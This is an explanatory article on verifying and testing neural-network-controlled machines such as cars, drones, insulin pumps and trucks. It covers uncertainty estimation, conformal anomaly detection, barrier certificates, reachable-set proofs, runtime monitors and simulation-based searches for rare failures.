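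Adapters work less well when the new machine's sensors differ from those that collected the original training data. Bagchi and colleagues expect adapters to handle modest differences, but larger ones may require a purpose-built model. Heavy trucks are a fairly mild case, with similar cameras in different positions. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026) describes a driving model in which the developers retrained the part that generates actions and left the vision and language parts fixed. They trained one version on 14,891 general truck scenarios and another on selected encounters with construction zones and accident scenes. Scarce data also limited the testing, which compared the versions on the same 26 real encounters, far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand.

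### Acting before the data are in

Some of a component's uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, such as electronic noise in a sensor, and no amount of data would remove it. Bagchi and colleagues call this aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

One way to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on different samples of the data. Suppose three networks forecast a wearer's glucose in half an hour as 90, 100 and 110 mg/dL, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100, and is the aleatory part. The variance between the forecasts is ((−10)² + 0² + 10²) / 3, or about 67, and is the epistemic part. Training on more records should bring the forecasts closer together and shrink the epistemic part, but the aleatory part would remain.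 The epistemic estimate can be misleadingly low, because networks with the same gap in their training data may agree and all be wrong. The split also depends on the device's inputs. An unexpected meal counts as chance if the pump has only a glucose sensor, but not if the wearer can enter meals.

A machine often has to act while its epistemic uncertainty is still large. Take a pump on a new wearer, in whom one unit of insulin lowers glucose by somewhere between 30 and 60 mg/dL. Glucose is 180 and the target is 110, a fall of 70. A pump that assumed 30 per unit would deliver 2.33 units, and a sensitive wearer would fall by 140, to a dangerous 40. A pump that assumed 60 would deliver 1.17 units. The sensitive wearer would then reach 110 and the least sensitive one 145, which is high but no emergency. The response also supplies the missing data. A fall of 35 shows that this wearer needs about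 twice as much insulin, so the next dose can be larger. (A real pump must also allow for meals and for the time insulin takes to act.)

Bagchi and colleagues outline a general version of this approach. The software keeps a set of possible environments, weighted by how well each fits the observations so far, and estimates how well the mission would go in each. An observation is valuable if it is expected to narrow the spread of those outcomes. The software rewards progress on the task and adds a bonus for informative actions. While much is unknown, the bonus outweighs the task reward, so the machine mostly gathers data before turning mostly to its task.

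However, the bonus can favor a large, unsafe first dose because it would reveal a lot about the new wearer. The safety limit must therefore be applied first, so that the machine tries only actions that are safe in every environment still in its set of candidates. This safeguard fails if the set omits the true environment. For example, a wearer whose glucose falls by 100 per unit would drop to about 63 on the "cautious" dose.

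### Recognising an unfamiliar input

The machine therefore needs a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those it learned from. Detecting them largely avoids the shortage of failure data, because a detector can learn from examples of normal operation alone.

It begins with a score for how unusual an input is. For a glucose forecast, the score can be the absolute difference between the forecast and the reading that follows. For a camera image, it can be the distance to the most similar image on file. A score of 24 means little by itself, so the developer collects a calibration set of n scores from normal operation, using data that played no part in training. The conformal p-value then places the new score among them:

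p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are 24 or higher, p is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05, where the added 1s count the new score itself. If none are that high, p is 0.01, the smallest value that 99 scores allow. Software that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less will do so for at most 5% of normal inputs. This is because a normal input's score comes from the same source as the 99 calibration scores. Leaving ties aside, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five.

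*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software library for the method, stresses that the guarantee on false alarms comes from the calibration, not the detector. A detector that scored at random would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would miss about 95% of the anomalies. Lower false-alarm rates require larger calibration sets. A car that checks its cameras ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. To hold false alarms to one an hour, it needs p-values as small as 1/36,000, which require at least 35,999 calibration scores.

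The argument from ranks requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Scores from consecutive sensor readings usually aren't. A meal that makes one glucose forecast inaccurate also affects the next few, so false alarms come in bursts. If the sensor drifts after calibration, normal scores may all rise above their calibration levels, pushing the false-alarm rate past 5%. Calibrating during an unusually erratic period has the opposite effect and makes real anomalies look normal.

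Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give a limit on the damage. Imagine swapping the new score with the i-th calibration score, and let dᵢ measure how much the swap changes the probability distribution of the whole sequence, from 0 (not at all) to 1. For an intended false-alarm rate α,

P(false alarm) ≤ α + (d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

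With 99 scores, α at 0.05 and every dᵢ at 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.15. In practice the dᵢ are rarely known.

Their remedy gives each past score a weight between 0 and 1, with more weight for scores from conditions like the present ones. This reduces the resolution of the p-values. If the weights add up to 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, however many scores are on file. Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of signals, using pre-trained forecasting models without further training. With one of these models, Chronos, the average false-positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for the unweighted method. They chose each method's best threshold with hindsight, and the rates varied between collections by more than the difference between these averages, so the advantage in a working device is uncertain.

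Adaptation also carries a safety risk. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method flags a change, then quickly adjusts to the new pattern and stops raising alarms. They consider this a benefit because it spares operators repeated warnings. In an insulin pump, however, a sensor that stayed faulty would soon pass as normal unless the first alarm remained active until someone checked the sensor. Deliberately falsified readings require other defences.

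### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. A driverless car may never have encountered a traffic light lying on the back of a truck, but it can safely drive on. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to judge whether a scene is dangerous, but only after a faster detector has flagged it. The detector converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists from normal operation. It flags a scene that is less familiar than 95% of the normal ones, but this threshold does not have the conformal guarantee. The language model then decides whether the machine should continue or switch to one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

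In timing tests for a drone, the model behind the detector took 0.028 seconds. GPT-4, accessed over a network and reasoning step by step, took 18.88 seconds on average. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that waiting for a diagnosis can cause the collision that the diagnosis is meant to prevent.

Sinha and colleagues' planner allows for the time the language model takes to answer. It computes a recovery route to each available landing area and makes all the routes share their first K seconds. After an alarm, the drone flies this shared part, usually slowing down, so it can still reach every landing area when the answer arrives. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after the danger appeared succeeded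 in 15%.

The method's guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within K seconds. The simulation assumed 1.5 seconds, in which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers less than 4 metres. In 18.88 seconds it covers 47 metres, and the simulated planner planned only 4 seconds ahead. Newer models will have different response times, but the planner still needs a firm upper limit on them, which a network connection may not provide. The chosen area may also be the wrong one, even if the drone reaches it. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

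Bagchi and colleagues list when to hand over to the slow reasoner as an open problem, along with the reasoner's delay and the errors of both parts. For some failures, a machine can skip the reasoner. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a detector for robots that responds in under 100 milliseconds and can directly trigger a return to an earlier state or a new plan. Running a fast and a slow monitor together catches more failures, but their false alarms add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports on Sentinel, which pairs a check on the consistency of a robot's actions with a vision-language model that judges the robot's progress. Sentinel detected every failure in the tests, but the combination raised the false-alarm rate to 13%. Stopping the robot at every alarm would therefore interrupt about one in eight runs that were going well.

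## Proving safety before deployment

Detectors and fallbacks act while a machine is running, but engineers can also try to prove before deployment that it cannot reach a dangerous state. A proof doesn't require records of failures, because it covers every state in a given range, including states missing from the test and training data. It does require a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, and it holds only as far as that description is accurate.

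### What a proof covers

A safety proof combines a model of the physical process, a controller, a set of starting states and a requirement. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an adaptive cruise control as a test problem. The model is a set of equations for the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, the first of which brakes on a fixed command of 2 metres per second squared. The second car's controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. The first car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at about 32 metres per second, and the second starts 10 to 11 metres along at about 30 metres per second. The requirement is that, for 5 seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the second car's speed.

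The proof covers all of the infinitely many starting states in these ranges, but not a starting gap of 60 metres, a first car that brakes at 6 m/s², or anything after the first five seconds.

### Barrier certificates

One way to prove safety is to find a barrier certificate. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 on every starting state.
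- B is above 0 on every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

A system that starts at or below 0 therefore stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This proof holds for all time and doesn't require computing trajectories.

Take a car that is x metres from the centre of its lane, with a network that corrects a fraction k of the offset at each step:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t)

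The fraction may vary from state to state, but suppose a verifier has proved that it always lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and an offset of 2 metres or more is unsafe. Let B = x² − 1. On the starting states x² is at most 1, so B is at most 0. On the unsafe states x² is at least 4, so B is at least 3. The change in B over one step is

B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t)) = ((1 − k)² − 1)·x(t)²

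Since 1 − k lies between 0.5 and 0.9, its square lies between 0.25 and 0.81, and the factor in front of x(t)² lies between −0.75 and −0.19. B therefore falls at every step, except at x = 0, where it stays at −1, so the car never gets 2 metres from the centre.

This proof depends on the network only through the two bounds on k, so it also holds for any other network that satisfies them. The bounds can be rough, because B never increases for any k from 0 to 2.

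The proof fails if the timing changes, and Bagchi and colleagues single out timing as something that verification of these systems must include. With the one-step measurement delay from the first section, the rule becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1). If k is 0.5, a car whose offset was −1 and is now 1 moves to 1.5, and B rises from 0 to 1.25. The car may still stay within 2 metres, but this B no longer proves that it will. The designer would have to add the previous offset to the state and look for another certificate.

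For more complicated systems, developers can train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A learner proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier searches for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. The procedure adds any such state to the training data and repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

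Verifying a certificate is the slow step. Henzinger and colleagues timed an existing tool on control barrier functions, a related kind of certificate with the opposite sign convention, for one satellite approaching another, a problem with six state variables. The tool took 50 seconds to verify a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It had not finished after two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. A simple verifier that checks a grid of states is also slow, because a grid with 100 points for each of six variables has 100⁶, or a trillion, points.

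### Reachable sets

Another method computes reachable sets, each containing all the states a system could be in at a particular time, allowing for its uncertainties. If no reachable set within the period of interest overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for that period.

Software can rarely compute these sets exactly, so it computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because those states may all be in the part that the software added.

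The added part tends to grow. In the lane example, suppose the software treats the offset x and the correction kx as unrelated quantities. The offset starts between −1 and 1, so the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and subtracting the second range from the first gives a new offset between −1.5 and 1.5. A second step gives −2.25 to 2.25, which includes unsafe states. The barrier certificate has already shown that the car never goes beyond 1 metre, but the software can't prove this because it ignores that a car to the right of the centre always gets a correction to the left.

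The shape of the sets causes further growth. Suppose a system's motion rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the software can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the box has 256 times its area. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares two ways to compute the set of positions and headings from which a simulated rover might hit an obstacle. NNV 2.0 stores sets as shapes, while the paper's own method computes a safety value at every point of a grid. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The grid method avoids the wrapping effect,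 in which error builds up as each step's set is enclosed in a simple shape, but the size of the grid limits the method to systems with few variables. The rover's three variables required a million grid points.

A neural network in the control loop adds further over-approximation. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, a verifier can bound its output from above with the line 0.75·(z + 1). The line is exact at both ends but gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Linear bounds are easy to combine, so the verifier can carry them through every layer to bound the controller's command. The errors accumulate across layers and then across time steps.

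Branch and bound reduces the excess by dividing the problem. The verifier computes bounds for the whole set of states, and if they are too loose for a proof, it splits the set and bounds each part separately. It then keeps splitting the parts it has not proved safe. In the lane example, one split at the centre is enough. For offsets between 0 and 1, the correction lies between 0 and 0.5, so the next offset lies between −0.5 and 1. For offsets between −1 and 0, the next offset lies between −1 and 0.5. Together these two ranges cover −1 to 1, which is the starting set, so the same bounds hold at every later step and the car stays safe. A verifier can also split a neuron's input at 0, after which a straight line describes each side exactly.

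Akinwande and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole loop. Their program, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds on the nonlinear terms in the physical equations as well as on the neurons. It can then carry one set of bounds through several time steps, which preserves relationships like the one between x and kx. CLIPPER can split the states midway through the motion as well as at the start. In a test on two systems with 96 parts each, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

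### Results on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a recurring competition for verification tools, and its 2025 edition included nine systems with neural-network controllers. These make up 12 problems because two of the systems have more than one controller. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reported results for CLIPPER and five other tools on these problems. Times are in seconds. An asterisk marks a requirement that does not hold, so its time is for computing the reachable sets, not for a proof.

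| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating weight 1 | 4 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight 2* | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| Cart with rotating weight 3* | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Simple car (unicycle model) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 2 × 25 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
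| Airplane* | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 14.6 | unsolved |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | unsolved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Robot navigation 1 | 4 | 2 × 64 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Robot navigation 2 | 4 | 2 × 64 | 105.5 | 7.4 |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, and its solutions included proofs for six of the eight requirements that hold. CORA solved eight problems, immrax seven, and the other three tools four each. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. CLIPPER's developers ran the comparison themselves, though they report checking every other tool's settings against those used for it in the competition.

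The number of neurons does not explain the running times well. The simple car's controller has 500 neurons, but CLIPPER's first bounds left the sign of the input uncertain for only seven of them. Most of the over-approximation came from the physics, and CLIPPER did not need to split a neuron in any of the problems. It was slower than CORA on the simple car and the navigating robot, probably because their motion rotates the set of states and CLIPPER stores its results as axis-aligned boxes.

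The two navigation controllers are the same size, but the second had adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Both tools verified the second controller much faster than the first. One pair of networks is weak evidence, but it suggests that the way developers train a controller can make it easier to verify.

All these results use models that simplify the physics by advancing in steps of 0.05 to 1 second and treating the rates of change as constant during each step. The proofs therefore apply to the states at the end of each step, in a model that differs slightly from continuous motion.

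### Why cameras are the hard case

The benchmark controllers receive positions and speeds as numbers. A camera-based controller receives an image, so a proof would have to cover every image the camera could produce at each position. No equation describes that set, since it depends on the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens. Trying to prove safety for every possible combination of pixel values would not work either, because nearly all of them show no road, and no controller could respond safely to every one.

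Some researchers replace the camera with an image generator. In an emergency-braking problem by Cai, Fan and Bak, a trained generator takes the distance to an obstacle and four small random numbers and produces an image. The generator and controller together form one large network that a verifier can analyse. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. For one controller, their method left 3,868 cells undecided, with neither a proof of safety nor a crash in simulation. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided. Part of their analysis does not use the network, because a car far enough from the obstacle is safe even with the weakest braking the controller can command. Such proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

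Lin and colleagues use a statistical model of the perception network's errors in place of a model of the images. Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway that extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues first ran the network on test images from a flight simulator and recorded its errors. They then chose limits that contained a given share of those errors, such as 99%. Finally, they assumed that the errors could take any values within the limits at any moment, including the worst possible sequence, and computed

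V(x) = smallest value of (10 − |p|) over all allowed errors and all times up to 20 seconds

where x is the starting state and p is the distance from the centreline. If V(x) is positive, no allowed sequence of errors can take the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

An aircraft that starts on the centreline passes this safety test when the error limits contain up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the proof fails for the original steering formula, but Lin and colleagues found other settings that pass. Engineers can therefore use the method to design a system as well as to check it.

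The 99.68% is the share of test images on which the error stayed within the limits, not the probability of a safe trip. If the camera took ten images a second and errors were independent, the chance that all 200 images in 20 seconds stayed within the limits would be only about 53%. One larger error would be very unlikely to take the aircraft off the runway, because the proof already allows for 20 seconds of the worst errors within the limits. However, errors are not independent, and glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next fifty. The test images were also simulated, so the figure applies to a real runway only to the extent that the simulator resembles one.

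Assuming the worst sequence of errors can reveal unsafe states that random trials miss. For a rover that navigates by camera in the dark, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each point on a grid of states. These runs missed many of the unsafe starting states that the proof method found, because a collision required a particular sequence of errors that rarely occurred by chance.

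### Joining proofs with contracts

The taxiing proof has two parts that different teams could supply. One concerns the perception network and the other the aircraft's motion, and each can have its own assume-guarantee contract:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Images resemble the test images | Errors stay within the limits |
| Steering and aircraft | Errors stay within the limits; speed is 5 metres per second; the aircraft starts on the centreline | The aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds |

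The steering controller's contract assumes that the perception network's errors stay within limits, which the network's own contract guarantees, so the two contracts combine. If the images resemble the test images, and the speed and starting position are as stated, the aircraft stays on the runway. A team that retrains the perception network only has to show that the new network's errors stay within the same limits, because the proof about steering still holds.

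A safety proof for a control loop can become circular. For example, an aircraft's perception system may work only near the centreline, but the aircraft needs working perception to stay there. Engineers avoid this circularity by arguing one time step at a time. If the aircraft is near the centreline now, perception is accurate now, so the aircraft will still be near the centreline at the next step. The argument requires the aircraft to start near the centreline.

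A guarantee can also weaken over time. For the rover in the dark, Lin and colleagues assume that the position error grows by up to 0.1 metres for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights. For each state, they compute how long the rover can drive unlit before a collision might become unavoidable. The rover then switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy, only when the contract between perception and steering is about to lapse.

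NASA's Lunar Gateway team uses contracts for requirements, verification and monitoring, and the taxiing example also shows how one contract can serve all three purposes. "Speed is 5 metres per second" is a requirement on the engine control and an assumption in the proof, and software can monitor it by comparing the measured speed with that value. Monitoring "Images resemble the test images" requires an out-of-distribution detector as a substitute for a direct check, and the safety argument must then account for the detector's errors.

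### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof holds only for its model. The usual reply is that software can check during operation whether the model still fits. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) provide a test of both claims for a car that follows another in a single lane.

Their model sets no fixed pattern for how the front car drives. It assumes only that the following car's controller runs at least once every T seconds, that its brakes deliver at least a deceleration b, and that the front car brakes no harder than b′. A controller may hold its speed v only if braking later would still prevent a collision:

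gap > v·T + v²/(2b) + L − v′²/(2b′)

Here v′ is the front car's speed and L is a car's length. For example, if both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with T = 1 second, b = 5 m/s², b′ = 8 m/s² and L = 5 metres, the gap must exceed 30 + 90 + 5 − 56.25 = 68.75 metres. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and continuous motion, to prove that a car whose controller follows such rules, and brakes whenever they fail, never hits the front car. The proof covers trips of any length.

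They then trained a neural network to drive a car in a simulator. When the car in front made emergency stops, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of which began in states where a crash was avoidable. It crashed in none of the runs when software checked each action against the proved rules and replaced unsafe actions.

Prebet and colleagues also checked the network itself by searching for states in which it would choose an action that the rules forbid. They found 14,917 regions of such states. They then trained a second network with more frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. A search of the second network still found 11,059 regions, and simulations that started from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. This count is not a crash rate, because the simulations started where the network was known to choose forbidden actions, but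 it shows that a clean test record can miss many failures.

The same experiment supports the objection. In the simulator's default configuration, "brake" meant lowering a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would respond by speeding up to 15. The proof did not apply to such a car, and Prebet and colleagues had to reconfigure the simulator and train their networks with direct braking. In 181 of the simulations in ordinary traffic, the car crashed even though it braked as the proof requires, because the simulator used coarse time steps. Such crashes disappeared with finer steps.

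The method that Prebet and colleagues used can also produce a monitor that checks whether the model allows each observed movement. One of their two safeguards acts only while the model fits, and in their experiments the simulator departed from the model so often that the monitor would have disabled that safeguard in most states. They replaced the monitor with a weaker check on whether safe driving was possible from the current state. Even then, they had to loosen the speed limits in the check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds that the model rules out. The record of zero crashes is therefore good evidence that checking actions works, but hardly any evidence that monitoring the model does.

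A certificate that can't be verified before deployment can still be partly checked during operation. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that verifies a certificate only for the states a satellite could reach in the near future. Each step took less than 16 milliseconds on average, within the 100 available. For a certificate that had failed full verification, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead. However, it predicts the satellite's future states from the same model the certificate relies on, so if that model is wrong, the monitor's results would be unreliable too.

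Physical trials can reveal errors in a model before deployment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements and checked them by proof and with monitors during operation. The monitors detected faults the developers had deliberately introduced. Tests on the physical arm exposed hardware limitations affecting requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

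A monitor cannot check some of a safety proof's assumptions until it is too late. A car's brakes may deliver 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on ice, but a monitor that compares the car's motion with the model cannot detect the difference until the car brakes hard. At 30 metres per second, the car then needs 150 metres to stop instead of 90, so the gap that the proof required is 60 metres too short. The designer could assume 3 m/s² from the start, which would require much longer gaps on dry roads, or estimate the road's grip during gentler braking. Monitoring works better for assumptions whose failure can be detected before safety depends on them, such as a limit on message delays.

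Engineers can also update the model during operation. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes through currents nobody can fully predict. Its developers accounted for uncertainty in the surroundings by computing reachable sets during the mission. Such a calculation can use the current the vehicle meets that day, but it has to finish in time for the vehicle to use the result.

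## Testing for rare failures

A test runs the machine's actual software on the road or in a simulator, so it can cover the cameras and large neural networks that are hardest to include in a proof. However, a well-built machine fails so rarely that a long run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. An insulin pump that has dosed safely on 3,000 days could still fail as often as once in 1,000 days.

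Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

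Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without causing a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and would have a 5% chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, so miles on quiet motorways cannot replace miles in a city. It also assumes that the car stays the same, so after a software update, the earlier miles count only if the developer can show that the update did not make the car less safe.

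Testing for less serious outcomes takes fewer miles of driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to test the injury rate, but they would leave the death rate almost unknown. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that nobody had a proven, practical way to determine a driverless car's safety before widespread use. Crash records from vehicles in service can supply the missing data, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

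### Searching for a violation

Developers can find failures sooner by searching for them in simulation. Falsification is a search for starting conditions and inputs that make a system violate a stated requirement. It uses the robustness score from signal temporal logic, which is negative when a run violates the requirement. As *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes, the software looks for inputs that lower the score and stops when it turns negative.

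In a hypothetical test, a car approaches a pedestrian on a straight road. The car must never come within 1 metre of the pedestrian while moving, so the score is the closest distance in metres minus 1. The car starts braking after half a second and slows by 6 metres per second squared, and the pedestrian stays in its path. The search can vary the car's speed and how far ahead the pedestrian steps out.

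| Test | Speed (m/s) | Pedestrian steps out (m ahead) | Closest distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 30 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 14 | 25 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 14 | 24 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The software chooses the first three tests so that they are spread across the range. It drops test 1, which has the highest score, and combines tests 2 and 3 to make test 4, which uses the speed from test 2 and a distance between those in tests 2 and 3. A small random change to test 4 then produces a violation. A pass-or-fail result would not have guided the search, because the first four tests all pass.

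The score is based on the distance to a pedestrian, not the accuracy of the car's perception network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring a model's accuracy, or how many of its neurons the tests activate, provides limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran searches of this kind on two research driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. They used fast simulators, which simplify the physics, and detailed ones, which take about two to four times as long per test. Their method, also called SimFusion, learns to predict when the two simulators will agree, and uses the fast one in those scenarios and the detailed one in the rest. The table gives the average number of failures and tests per run over six runs, counting only failures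 that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Scenario | Hours per run | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 247 of 410 |
| Car cutting in | 2.5 | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 177 of 305 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 44 of 118 |

Many of these failures are not collisions. In the lane-change scenario, for example, stopping more than 2 metres from the goal also counts as a failure. The study does not compare the search with randomly generated scenarios, so it does not show how much the search itself contributed. SimFusion did find 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random.

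A method can also reach a high failure count by finding the same failure many times. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and measured how many groups each method reached. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion reached 94% of the groups, while a method that predicted results instead of simulating every test reached only 11%, despite finding 164 failures per run.

A search can also get stuck where every small change raises the score, although a violation exists elsewhere. The experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* used requirements that a standard search violated in 55% to 90% of attempts, so up to 45% of attempts missed a violation that was known to exist. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly when testers don't know where failures lie and the hardest cases have revealed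 none. Testers can also start from near-misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a tool that finds moments in simulated drives when the car almost failed and makes small changes around them. Many of these near-misses then became failures.

If a search finds no failures, the 3/n bound does not apply. The bound requires trials drawn at random from the conditions of use, but each test in a search depends on the results of earlier ones. A thousand tests from a search without a failure may be better or worse evidence than a thousand random ones, depending on how good the search is.

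### Looking for likely failures

A search that minimises only the score may settle on a failure that requires absurd conditions. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the aim as

maximise Pr(conditions and inputs), given that the system violates the requirement

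The testing program adds a disturbance at each time step and learns from many simulated runs which sequences of disturbances lead to failure. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices to increase a numerical reward.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the testing program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The assumed errors average zero, and their spread grows with distance. At 50 metres, for example, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

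At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the error it added, so less probable errors give a lower reward. If a run ends without a collision, the program also receives a penalty, which is larger the further the truck stayed from the other vehicle. The total reward is therefore highest when fairly ordinary errors cause a collision.

With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the 3/n rule, its collision rate under these assumed errors could still be as high as 0.15% per cut-in. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Warner and colleagues had also used about 4,500 runs to choose the program's settings, more than twice the number of random runs. But every setting they tried caused collisions in at least 3% of its 300 runs, so the advantage over random testing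 doesn't depend on the tuning.

The 94.6% is the collision rate under errors chosen to cause collisions, so it does not measure how often the truck would crash in service. The collisions were also very similar, a common problem with this method called mode collapse. Warner and colleagues sorted the error sequences into three patterns and found that the program often shifted the vehicle's apparent position to the right before a collision, although only errors to the left helped to cause one.

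They also tried a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling. It trains a generator of error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, and retrains the generator on those. After 1,000 training runs, it caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and needed less improbable errors. In four of the nine, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, which a developer can fix.

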